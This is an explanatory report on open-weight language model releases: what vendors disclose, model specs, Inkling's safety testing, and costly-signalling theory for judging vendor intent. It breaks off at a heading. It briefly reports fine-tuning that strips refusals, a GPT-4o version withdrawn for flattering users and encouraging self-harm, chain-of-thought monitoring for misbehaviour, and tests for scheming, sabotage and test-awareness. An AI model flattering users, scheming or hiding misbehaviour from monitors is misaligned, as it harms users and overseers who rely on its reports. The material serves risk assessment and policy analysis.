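# What developers of open-weight language models say about their values and intent, and what their releases reveal

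## What an open-weight release contains and what it leaves unsaid

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The company or institute that trains the model and publishes those parameters is its vendor. Someone who downloads the model gets a working copy but cannot determine from the copy alone why the vendor released it, how the vendor meant it to behave, or what harm the vendor thought the release might cause. Vendors differ widely in how much they say about these questions, and some say almost nothing.

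### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by calculating with a very long series of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts text well. Further training on chosen examples turns it into an assistant that answers most requests and refuses some. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in its report on open weights that the model's behaviour follows from its weights. So the file contains only numbers, with no line that reads "refuse to help with malware", and the model's refusals appear when it runs.

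Someone can download a model's weights and still lack the hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, even with its numbers stored at reduced precision. Those processors cost about $200,000 in total, not including servers. A small model with 8 billion parameters can run on a personal computer.

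Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. It takes far less data, money and skill than training a model from scratch. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, or a university on a language that the original training text barely covered. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to stop them refusing requests. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that vendors can at best make this laborious.

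Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, distilled the 8-billion-parameter model just mentioned from its much larger reasoning model, R1. A developer can do this without the original model's weights, by collecting outputs from a model that runs only on its vendor's servers. The trained model can also pick up the original's habits, so a company may release a model with habits that nobody there chose.

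### Open weights, open source and access through a server

Many of the best-known models, including Claude and the main GPT models, are closed, meaning their vendors do not release the weights. Customers send text to the vendor's servers through a web page or an API (a connection for other programs) and get text back.

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To provide these freedoms, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer that cannot share the data may keep it private,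 but must still describe where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2 that comes with its full training data and with snapshots saved during training. Researchers added new information to the training data and then watched the model memorise or forget it. With only the finished weights, they could have asked the model questions and examined its internal activity, but they could not have run that study or traced an answer back to the text behind it.

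Most releases disclose much less than Olmo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the definition requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) treats openness as a spectrum and places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along it, because Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all. The long-running dispute over whether open weights are open enough shapes the argument over disclosure rules.

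As of late 2026, the main Chinese vendors of open-weight models are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax and Xiaomi (MiMo). The main American vendors include Meta (Llama and Muse), Nvidia (Nemotron), Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Amazon (Ergo), Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling) and Arcee AI (Trinity). The largest European vendor is Mistral, which put the weights of its newest large model online in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Lambert and Brand (2026) surveyed the adoption of about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since widened their lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that the strongest open-weight model in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model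 had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap for Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days.

### What comes with the weights

A vendor decides which documents to publish beside the weights. The usual candidates are these:

| Item | What it holds | Usual state in an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained parameters, normally with the code needed to run them | Present by definition |
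| Model card | The model's uses, training, test results and limits | Common, of very uneven depth |
| Technical report | A longer account of design, training and testing | Common for large models, thin on data |
| Licence | The terms for using, changing and redistributing the model | Nearly always present |
| Acceptable use policy | The uses that the vendor forbids | Some vendors only; may be part of the licence |
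| Model spec | How the vendor wants its models to behave, and why | A separate document, where one exists |
| Training data | The text the model learned from, or a full description of it | Usually missing |
| Training code | The programs that prepared the data and ran the training | Usually missing |

Licences come in two broad kinds. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use, change and redistribution. A custom licence adds conditions, such as a separate agreement for companies above a certain revenue or a list of forbidden uses. Some vendors also ban distillation, which means customers may not train other models on the outputs. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these terms.

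Of these items, the model spec addresses behaviour most directly. OpenAI publishes one, which its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a changing document that covers "both background values and explicit, legible rules". The company argues that publishing it gives outsiders something concrete to examine and question. Without such a document, an outsider who sees a model decline a request cannot easily tell whether the refusal reflects a policy or an accident of training.

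The omissions follow a fairly old pattern. White, Haddad and colleagues (2024) complained in *The Model Openness Framework* that most developers released only a model's architecture and final parameters. Model cards and technical reports gave little or no detail on where the training data came from, how developers fine-tuned the model, or how they aligned it, meaning how they trained it to behave as they wanted. Outsiders often could not reproduce the test results because developers had not disclosed their test data and methods.

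Developers can try to make an open model safer by filtering dangerous material, such as certain biology texts, out of its training data. Some studies report that this greatly reduces what the model knows about biological weapons, but one test of filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues say that precise comparison is difficult partly because model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered or how much computing power the filtering took. A model card that says "we filtered harmful content" could therefore be describing thorough filtering or a minimal effort.

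### Why a vendor cannot take a release back

The vendor of a closed model can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected version or delete the original from its own page, but every existing copy would still work.

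Deleting a model's weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, would do little to stop the model spreading, because people who have the weights can pass them on by other means. Mistral showed this in 2023 when it released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a system in which users exchange pieces of a file directly, with no central server to shut down. Legal tools such as takedown requests have little effect on a model that fits on a laptop. The largest models need data-centre hardware, however, and NTIA observes that these tools may have more effect where users depend on commercial data centres.

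People also build on the models they download. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's autumn survey by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that developers have made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), by 华尔街见闻, covers the survey's summer edition, which looked at open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the United States between January and July. Most were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular hardware. If such a model behaves strangely, the cause may lie with the original vendor or with anyone who handled it afterwards.

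A company that publishes a model's weights loses much of its ability to see and control how people use the model. A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, scan their requests for signs of misuse and close accounts. A company that publishes weights can do this only for people who use its own servers. Users can easily switch off any filters it ships with the model. The remaining evidence of use is indirect. Hugging Face counts downloads, but the counts don't show what people did with the files. Services that route requests to many models publish usage figures, but only for their own traffic.

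All of this makes the vendor's decision before release more important. A vendor can stage a release only before it publishes the weights, for example by giving vetted researchers access first and waiting for problems to surface. NTIA notes that useful research of this kind may take months or even years. Yet *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. Each vendor sets its own standard, and outsiders often can't see what it is.

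### Three questions inside the word "values"

When people ask about the values behind an open-weight model, they may be asking any of three things.

They may want to know the vendor's **motive**, its reason for releasing the weights. The vendor might hope to sell something that goes with the model, help science, keep power over AI from concentrating in a few hands, or do some combination of these.

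They may want to know the model's **intended behaviour**, which is how the vendor meant it to act as shipped, before anyone else fine-tuned it. This includes what the model should refuse and how it should treat contested subjects.

Or they may want to know the **accepted risk**, the harm that the vendor knew might follow from release and judged tolerable. The size of that risk depends heavily on the baseline. NTIA recommends looking at marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models, existing open models and ordinary tools such as search engines already make possible. A vendor that reasons this way may call a risk small because similar models are already available. NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one.

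A model's licence, its model card and its developer's stated motive can give readers very different information. In an invented example, a cloud-computing company called Tallis publishes a model, Tallis-70B, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model card lists test scores in mathematics and coding. In a blog post, the chief executive writes that Tallis wants developers to build on its model and then rent its servers.

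Even if the post is perfectly honest, it explains Tallis's motive but not how Tallis meant the model to respond to a teenager who asks about drug doses, or to a question about a disputed border. A company that wants to rent out servers might train a very cautious model because its corporate customers dislike embarrassment, or it might train one with hardly any restrictions and leave those to the developers. The post also doesn't help readers judge the risk. Tallis's engineers may have found that a day of fine-tuning turned the model into a competent assistant for writing malware, and management may have decided that this was tolerable because older models could do the same.

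Now suppose that Tallis also publishes a model spec, which states that the model should refuse to write malware and should present both sides of territorial disputes. The spec makes the intended behaviour much clearer, but not the motive, since a company seeking profit and one acting out of public spirit might write the same spec. The accepted risk is also still unknown, because the spec describes the model that Tallis shipped, and the danger comes largely from what other people turn it into. Tallis's management could have approved a firm rule against malware, expected strangers to strip it out within a week, and released the model anyway.

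Finally, suppose Tallis publishes its internal risk assessment, including the malware finding and its reasons for going ahead. Readers would learn what harm the company was prepared to tolerate, but not why it wanted to release the model at all or what the model should say about the border. If Tallis had never run the fine-tuning test, it would have exposed the public to the same danger without knowingly accepting it. When a company publishes no such finding, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it skipped the test or withheld the result.

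## Why an explicit statement of values matters

A vendor could clear up much of this uncertainty by writing down what it intended and publishing the result. The argument that it should do so runs in four steps:

1. People who use a model, or build on it, need to know which of its odd behaviours are defects and which are design choices.
2. The behaviour alone often fits both explanations, so they need the vendor's stated intention as a standard.
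3. They need it more when the weights are open, because the vendor cannot correct the copies people already hold, and because its choices pass into the models they build.
4. Once the vendor has stated its intention in public, people can hold the vendor to it.

All four are roughly right, but some claim too much as they stand.

### Defect or design choice

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), which announced two open-weight language models, contains an example of the problem. The models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In one demonstration, the instructions forbid the model to say "5" in any form, and a user then asks it to count to five. The model's answer complies, ending on "about 4.9", but its chain of thought uses the forbidden number repeatedly.

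A developer who came across this might well report it as a bug, but OpenAI explains that it chose not to train the chain of thought directly. Its research suggests that people can use a model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour as long as nobody has trained that reasoning to look well behaved. It also warns developers not to show the reasoning to users. A developer who tried to fix the model by training its reasoning to obey would remove a feature that OpenAI left in on purpose.

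Users can recognise many defects without knowing what the vendor intended, as when a model gives a hospital the wrong dose. The vendor's intention matters most where reasonable people disagree about the right behaviour, for instance over how much a model should tell an adult about dangerous drugs.

An instruction such as "be helpful and safe" doesn't determine how a model should trade a user's freedom against a possible harm, however capable the model is. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) grants that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test. This trade-off has no such test, so somebody at the vendor makes the choice or leaves it to the training data by default. Users can't tell which happened unless the vendor explains.

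Many developers may already have an unpublished document that could serve as a statement of values. In a common training method, paid contractors rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Wikipedia's article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* notes that these contractors worked from internal guidelines that companies did not publish.

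### What changes when the weights are open

The developer of a closed model can reveal its intentions by correcting the model's behavior. When OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users heavily, the public learned that the company did not want that much flattery. A developer of open weights can also publish a corrected model, but people who already have the old one may never hear of it.

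People who find a model through a copy may miss an explanation that its developer adds later. Someone unconnected with Thinking Machines has uploaded a copy of its Inkling model to Hugging Face. The copy's page, titled *Inkling*, refers readers to one fixed revision of the company's model card. If Thinking Machines later adds an explanation to its card, people who follow that reference will still read the old text.

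If a vendor publishes its statement of values after releasing the weights, it may have fitted the statement to behaviour that users had already found. This is a reason to publish the two together, though a late statement is better than none.

A vendor's choices can also affect models it had no part in making. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. Suppose Inkling gives an oddly one-sided answer about a political dispute. Thinking Machines may have intended that answer, Moonshot may have intended it for Kimi K2.5 and Inkling learned it from the data, or nobody may have intended it. A statement of values from Thinking Machines would help readers assess the first possibility, and one from Moonshot would help with the second.

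How much of this passes from one model to the next will vary, and a careful builder can test the finished product directly. So the point about derivatives mainly shows that a statement of values could also benefit people who aren't the vendor's customers.

### Holding a vendor to its word

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it many times. OpenAI says its public repository includes every version released from February 2025 onwards, so anyone can see what changed. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, compared the second version with the first by hand, expressed some concern about one of the key changes and called the rest clearly positive. Outsiders could make that comparison only because OpenAI had published the document. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many of its revisions.

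A published spec binds OpenAI only weakly, though. Critics can embarrass the company by quoting the spec but can't compel it to do anything, and OpenAI can change the text. The spec also usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects its models to reach within three months, so the company can answer many complaints by saying the model isn't there yet. Dated versions of the spec limit this excuse, because a gap that lasts a year is hard to explain by a three-month lead.

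### How a model spec works

OpenAI's spec opens with the company's goals, which include preventing serious harm and keeping its "license to operate". These goals help people interpret the rules that follow. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone.

Instead it trains them to follow a **chain of command**, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from the developer who builds a product on the model, and from the user. Every rule in the spec has a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher authority.

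| Kind of rule | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Neither developers nor users | Do not help someone make a bomb |
| User-level default | Developers and users, by explicit instruction | Be truthful and objective |
| Guideline-level default | Developers and users, even by implication | Tone and style |

If a user asks the model to insult them for fun, the model should generally go along, because the rule against abuse is a default that users can override. But it should refuse to help make a bomb, however the user phrases the request. OpenAI has few hard rules and reserves them mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command.

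Rules like these still leave grey areas, so the spec includes worked examples near the boundary. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies the plan, while the bad one first asks the user to consider the ethics of selling tobacco. OpenAI wants one reader to be able to take a realistic request and write an answer that a second reader would recognise as inside or outside the rules.

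That lets people test models against the spec. OpenAI has also published a set of test scenarios, the Model Spec Evals, which covers as many of the spec's claims as possible with a small number of examples. With open weights, an outsider can run such tests on the exact model that other people are using and be sure that the vendor has not changed it in between.

A failed test shows that the model departs from the spec but not why. OpenAI lists several possible causes, none of which requires bad faith. Training may not yet reflect a new rule, or may have accidentally taught the model something contrary to the rules, and it can't cover every situation that real users produce. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. An outsider can't tell from the spec which cause applies, because OpenAI deliberately leaves out the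 details of how it trains its models.

OpenAI also can't guarantee parts of the spec once people can download the model. Developers and users can't override a hard rule with instructions, but a developer who has the weights can remove it by fine-tuning. OpenAI promises never to use its hidden instructions to ChatGPT to make the model less objective on purpose, but it can't promise this for a company that runs gpt-oss on its own servers. OpenAI doesn't monitor the model there either.

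### Does the spec cover the released weights?

OpenAI's Model Spec applies to gpt-oss, because *Introducing gpt-oss* explicitly states that OpenAI's objective in the later stages of training was to align the models with it. Read literally, the spec itself excludes gpt-oss. Its opening limits it to models that power OpenAI's products, including its API, and an OpenAI help page states that the company doesn't serve gpt-oss through its API or ChatGPT.

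Test results also depend on which version of the spec is used. The gpt-oss weights date from August 2025 and will never change, while OpenAI has continued to revise the spec. Someone who tests gpt-oss against today's text may mark the model as failing a rule written after its release. OpenAI reports a small effect of this kind in its own results, because it measured older models against newer policies. The archive lets a tester pick the version that was in force when the model was released.

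Thinking Machines also has a model spec, but as of early December there appears to be no public copy. The company writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, its July 2026 statement on Inkling, that outside testers probed the model for violations of "our model spec". Neither its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) nor its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) mentions the spec. People who download Inkling therefore seem to lack the standard that the testers used.

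Conclusions about these two American companies do not necessarily hold for Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek or the publicly funded projects. A vendor without a spec could produce one with little effort by adopting OpenAI's, which is in the public domain, and listing the points on which it disagrees.

### Thinking Machines on Inkling

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* is one of the fuller explanations a vendor has given for an open release. It appeared after the weights did, on 31 July 2026, sixteen days after Inkling and one day after the smaller Inkling-Small.

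Thinking Machines gives several reasons for openness. It argues that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, and so should be able to shape their models directly. It acknowledges that every model, including its own, carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and argues that open weights let others inspect and revise these. It also fears that without strong open models, expertise in training and running AI would be concentrated in a few laboratories. It doesn't list commercial advantage as a reason, though its launch post, *Inkling* (2026), recommends the model partly because customers can fine-tune it on Tinker, the company's own service.

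Thinking Machines weighs these benefits against the risk of misuse. It cites Anthropic's April report that the closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws and written working attacks without human guidance. Open weights would give both defenders and attackers these capabilities, and the company considers the net effect uncertain.

The company's answer is to release models in stages. A vendor can first give a limited group access through an API, then open the API to the public under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. A fine-tuning service such as Tinker is an intermediate step. Customers can adapt the model, but the vendor keeps the weights and can cut off anyone who abuses the service. Early access gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses. The company admits that each time access widens, more people who might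 misuse the model also get in.

Inkling was not among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines asked mainly whether its release would add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available. This is a version of the marginal risk that NTIA recommends measuring. Because Inkling accepts images and audio and is easy to customise, the company considered whether it might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, as well as whether it had new ones.

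It then tested the two models in three ways:

- **Internal tests** covered knowledge and practical skills in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and in cyberattacks, as well as a wide range of other misuse. A separate set paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The results were in line with other open-weight models.
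- **Outside tests** by four organisations took place before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the model spec, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and cyber skills. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could tell when it was under test. They found no ability that would meaningfully increase risk, or, where safeguards were the issue, no sign that Inkling's were meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.
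- **Adversarial fine-tuning** removed the model's refusals. Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. These versions offered no new help compared with existing open models.

The fine-tuning study is the most informative of the three for an open release, because it examines what others can turn the model into. As the company describes it, though, the study was milder than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. OpenAI also removed refusals, but it trained the model on specialised biology and cybersecurity data as well, as a determined attacker might. This extra training shows more of what someone could teach the model, whereas removing refusals alone shows what it already knows. OpenAI concluded that even these versions fell short of its threshold for high capability, and it had three independent groups of experts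 review the method.

The comparison with existing models has its own weakness, because other vendors set the baseline. If one company releases something more dangerous, every later release looks safer. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) calculated in November that Thinking Machines' next large model would become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the company released its weights. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) shows at least one Chinese model scoring higher on each of six tests of coding and automated research. The company could therefore still point to stronger models, but only because Chinese vendors had released them. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

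The company kept the weights of Inkling 2 Small closed at launch, citing its July statement. It intended to release them the following week, after outside safety testing had finished. Because the company had written in that statement that it would widen access only when the evidence supports it, a critic could fairly ask why it announced a timetable before it had the results.

Thinking Machines describes its statement as a framework, not a complete standard for release. The company has yet to settle how strong the evidence must be before a vendor widens access, how much to allow for uncertainty, which developments should halt the process, and how to measure society's readiness. It is also unsure whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data, since a capable model might work out the missing parts. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with criteria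 for access and conditions for stopping.

These gaps matter because they concern the risk the company accepted. The statement explains why the company thought Inkling safe enough, but it doesn't set a threshold for "material" risk, so a reader couldn't use it to predict the next decision. The statement covers motive quite fully but includes very little about intended behaviour, which the unpublished spec would describe.

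### Three objections

If any buyer can retrain a model in an afternoon, fine-tuning makes the vendor's intention irrelevant. Thinking Machines itself writes that nobody should treat refusals as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model.

One reason is that many people use a model without changing its weights. OpenAI arranged for more than a dozen companies to offer gpt-oss at launch, including Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, and customers of a hosting company may well get the model with its original behaviour. People who do fine-tune also need to know what they are starting from, as the case of the chain of thought shows. But the objection holds for malicious users. The public needs the vendor's tests of modified versions, and its reasons for accepting the results, to judge what those users could produce.

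Asking for "the company's values" can seem naive, because researchers, lawyers and salespeople at one vendor may want different things from a model. OpenAI's description of how it writes its Model Spec partly supports this concern. Dozens of people have written text for the document, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI says that nobody can hold the full set of behaviours and their consequences in their head.

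Yet the process produces one text. A company can settle on a rule that its staff support for different reasons, just as a parliament can pass a law. OpenAI found that its staff could often agree once they had to write the trade-offs down precisely. The objection is stronger against statements of motive. If ten managers approved a release for ten different reasons, an honest company would give several of those reasons and admit that people weighed them differently.

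**Statements are public relations.** Companies have an interest in sounding responsible, and some of their statements are so broad that they could hardly be false. Thinking Machines' mission, to build AI that "extends human will and judgment", is compatible with almost any model the company might release.

Other statements are easier to prove wrong. Anyone with enough computing power can strip Inkling's refusals and check whether the result is more dangerous than its rivals. The July statement also promised grants for safety research "shortly", and in August Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for work on open-weight models. OpenAI sets itself a useful standard when it writes that a spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". The tobacco example meets that standard, since some readers will think the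 model should raise the ethics first.

A developer often doesn't need to know whether a vendor believes what it publishes. If an OpenAI model lectures someone who wants to sell tobacco, the developer can look up the example in OpenAI's document and report a defect, even if OpenAI wrote it all to please regulators.

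## When a statement or an act is evidence of intent

Predicting a vendor's next decision is harder than reporting a defect, because a regulator or large customer needs to know whether the vendor would keep its word once that became expensive. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in job applicants and governments.

### What a free statement can convey

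**Cheap talk** is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. It can still inform people when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. If a vendor writes that its model needs eight processors, readers can believe the number, because the vendor gains nothing if customers buy the wrong hardware.

Safety is different, since a vendor usually wants the public to worry a little less than it should. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a free message can convey in such cases. Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and only the vendor knows it. The public wants to prepare for the true level, while the vendor would like it to prepare for 0.12 less. The public can't trust an exact figure, because the vendor would understate it. The vendor can credibly send at most two messages, "low"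 for anything up to 0.74 and "high" for anything above.

The cut-off falls at 0.74 because the public responds to each message by preparing for the middle of its range, which is 0.37 for the lower message and 0.87 for the higher one. A vendor whose model sits exactly at 0.74 would like the public to prepare for 0.62, which is equally far from both, so the vendor has no reason to prefer either message. If the vendor's wishes differ from the public's by only 0.01, up to seven different messages can work. Once the difference reaches 0.25, messages alone convey no information.

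No real vendor fits this model exactly, but it explains why "low risk" can cover such a wide range and why an admission of high risk deserves more attention. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune away the models' refusals and that it could not then intervene. A vendor has little reason to invent such a warning, but people who followed open models already knew about this risk, so OpenAI lost little by publishing the warning.

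### The likelihood ratio

The **likelihood ratio** measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Here the two explanations are that the vendor is sincere, meaning it would accept a real loss to keep its word, and that it is insincere.

likelihood ratio = (chance of the evidence if the vendor is sincere) ÷ (chance of the evidence if it is insincere)

An outsider starts with some prior odds that the vendor is sincere and updates them:

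**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose Tallis, the invented company from earlier, is considering two sentences for its website. One is a general pledge: "We are committed to developing AI responsibly, for the benefit of everyone." The other is a specific promise with a penalty: "Before we publish any weights, an outside laboratory will fine-tune the model for cyberattacks and publish its results in full, and we will pay $20 million to charity if we release without this test."

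With invented figures, and an outsider who begins undecided, the two compare as follows:

| Sentence | Chance that a sincere vendor prints it | Chance that an insincere vendor prints it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pledge | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Penalty clause | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |

The general pledge barely changes the outsider's estimate of whether Tallis is sincere, because nearly every vendor would print it. The penalty clause raises even odds of sincerity to 6 to 1, but someone who started out thinking that Tallis had a 10% chance of being sincere would reach only 40%.

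Leaving out the penalty clause is much weaker evidence, since most sincere vendors in this example leave it out too, perhaps because their lawyers object. If Tallis leaves it out, the undecided outsider should lower the probability that Tallis is sincere from 50% to about 42%.

Nobody knows these percentages for real vendors. An outsider can estimate them roughly by checking how many vendors make the same promise, including those with poor records, and by asking what a vendor that planned to break it would lose by making it. Multiplying the ratios of ten similar blog posts as if each were independent evidence is also a mistake, because one communications department may have written them all.

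### Why the cost has to differ

A **costly signal** is a statement or act that disadvantages the sender, either immediately or if the sender later breaks its word. It is evidence of intent only if the disadvantage would deter insincere developers but not sincere ones.

Suppose Tallis would gain $5 million in business if customers believed its $20 million penalty clause. A sincere Tallis intends to run the tests and expects to lose about $1 million through delays, so signing is worthwhile. An insincere Tallis intends to skip them. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, it expects to pay $10 million and does better not to sign. But if the chance is only 10%, the expected penalty falls to $2 million, and the insincere company will sign too. The clause is then poor evidence of intent, because a company that skips the tests is unlikely to be caught.

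*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and startup investment, follows the economist Michael Spence in treating signals as informative because some senders need more knowledge and effort than others to produce them. Generative AI reduces that effort, which can make signals less informative. In the study's experiments, employers and investors were 4 to 9% less accurate in their choices when applicants and founders had access to ChatGPT. A long, polished safety document used to show at least that a vendor had paid competent people to write it, but a language model can now draft one in minutes.

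In the same experiments, AI made evaluators' judgments of senders from non-English-speaking countries more accurate, presumably because evaluators stopped mistaking weak English for weak ability. Readers of Chinese vendors' English documents might benefit in the same way.

### Four ways to pay

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They describe four mechanisms from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by the political scientist Kai Quek, who distinguishes them by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

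| Mechanism | When the vendor pays | If the vendor keeps its word | Possible act by an open-weight vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | Sign a penalty clause |
| Sunk costs | At once | It has still spent the money | Build a laboratory to test modified models |
| Installment costs | Later, often bit by bit | It still pays | Staff a misuse desk for five years |
| Reducible costs | At once | It recovers some or all of the money | Leave a refundable deposit |

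By agreeing to the penalty clause, Tallis would limit its own later choices. An ordinary public promise does the same, except that the penalty for breaking it is embarrassment and perhaps lost customers. Signing would show that Tallis expects to run the tests, or that it doubts anyone will enforce the clause. It would not show that Tallis would cancel a release after a bad result, because the clause only requires it to run the tests and let the laboratory publish the results.

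Promises like this can also weaken with time. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rival states that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems that also apply to companies. First, whoever made the promise may grow so powerful that the original penalty looks small. $20 million might be a serious loss for Tallis this year but a minor one once a single model can earn it $2 billion. Second, whoever made the promise may change, for instance when a new chief executive inherits a promise that a predecessor believed in.

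Money that a vendor has already spent doesn't raise the problem of enforcement. If Tallis spends $5 million on a laboratory that attacks modified versions of its models, someone who controls a budget there probably wants to know the results. But an indifferent company would build the same laboratory if its corporate customers insisted on the tests. Either way, the spending doesn't commit Tallis to act on what the laboratory finds. The same spending is also stronger evidence when the company is small, because $5 million is a sacrifice for a startup but hardly noticeable for Alibaba or Google.

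Announcing a misuse desk, which would collect reports of harm and publish corrected models, would be very weak evidence of Tallis's intent, since Tallis could close the desk the next spring. Quek notes that a sender may need to bind itself to future payments to make them believable. Tallis could do so with a contract that is expensive to cancel. After three years of payments, the desk would be decent evidence that Tallis cares what happens after a release. It would not show that Tallis knows what happens, because a vendor of open weights sees mainly what people choose to report.

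Quek illustrates reducible costs with someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. The packing makes the threat easier to carry out and easier to believe. Tallis could deposit $20 million with a third party and get it back when an auditor confirms that the promised tests took place. The deposit would be stronger than the penalty clause because nobody would have to sue Tallis for the money. It would show that Tallis expects to pass the audit, but it would show nothing about matters the audit leaves out, such as how the model should discuss a disputed border.

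Some examples in the CSET report's table fit their categories loosely. The table lists publishing the results of internal audits as a reducible cost for companies, though it isn't obvious how a company would recover that cost. The report also defines costly signals by the penalty senders face if they back down. Strictly, that definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender bears whatever it does next.

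### Whether people notice the difference

Quek tested the mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory. Each learned about a single mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. These were the average ratings:

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
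|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover the money. With the other mechanisms, a low cost did no better than none, perhaps because people took a half-hearted sacrifice as a sign that the sender couldn't face a larger one. High costs made the threat more believable with every mechanism except installments, where the gain over a free threat was too small to rule out chance. The ratings differ even at zero cost, probably because of the wording, so the mechanisms are hard to compare.

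The experiments measured what people believe about imaginary countries, not whether those beliefs are correct. More than half of the participants who read the version of the threat with no sunk cost found it credible. If readers treat companies the same way, a vendor can benefit somewhat from a general pledge, which helps explain why so many publish one.

### The CSET case study

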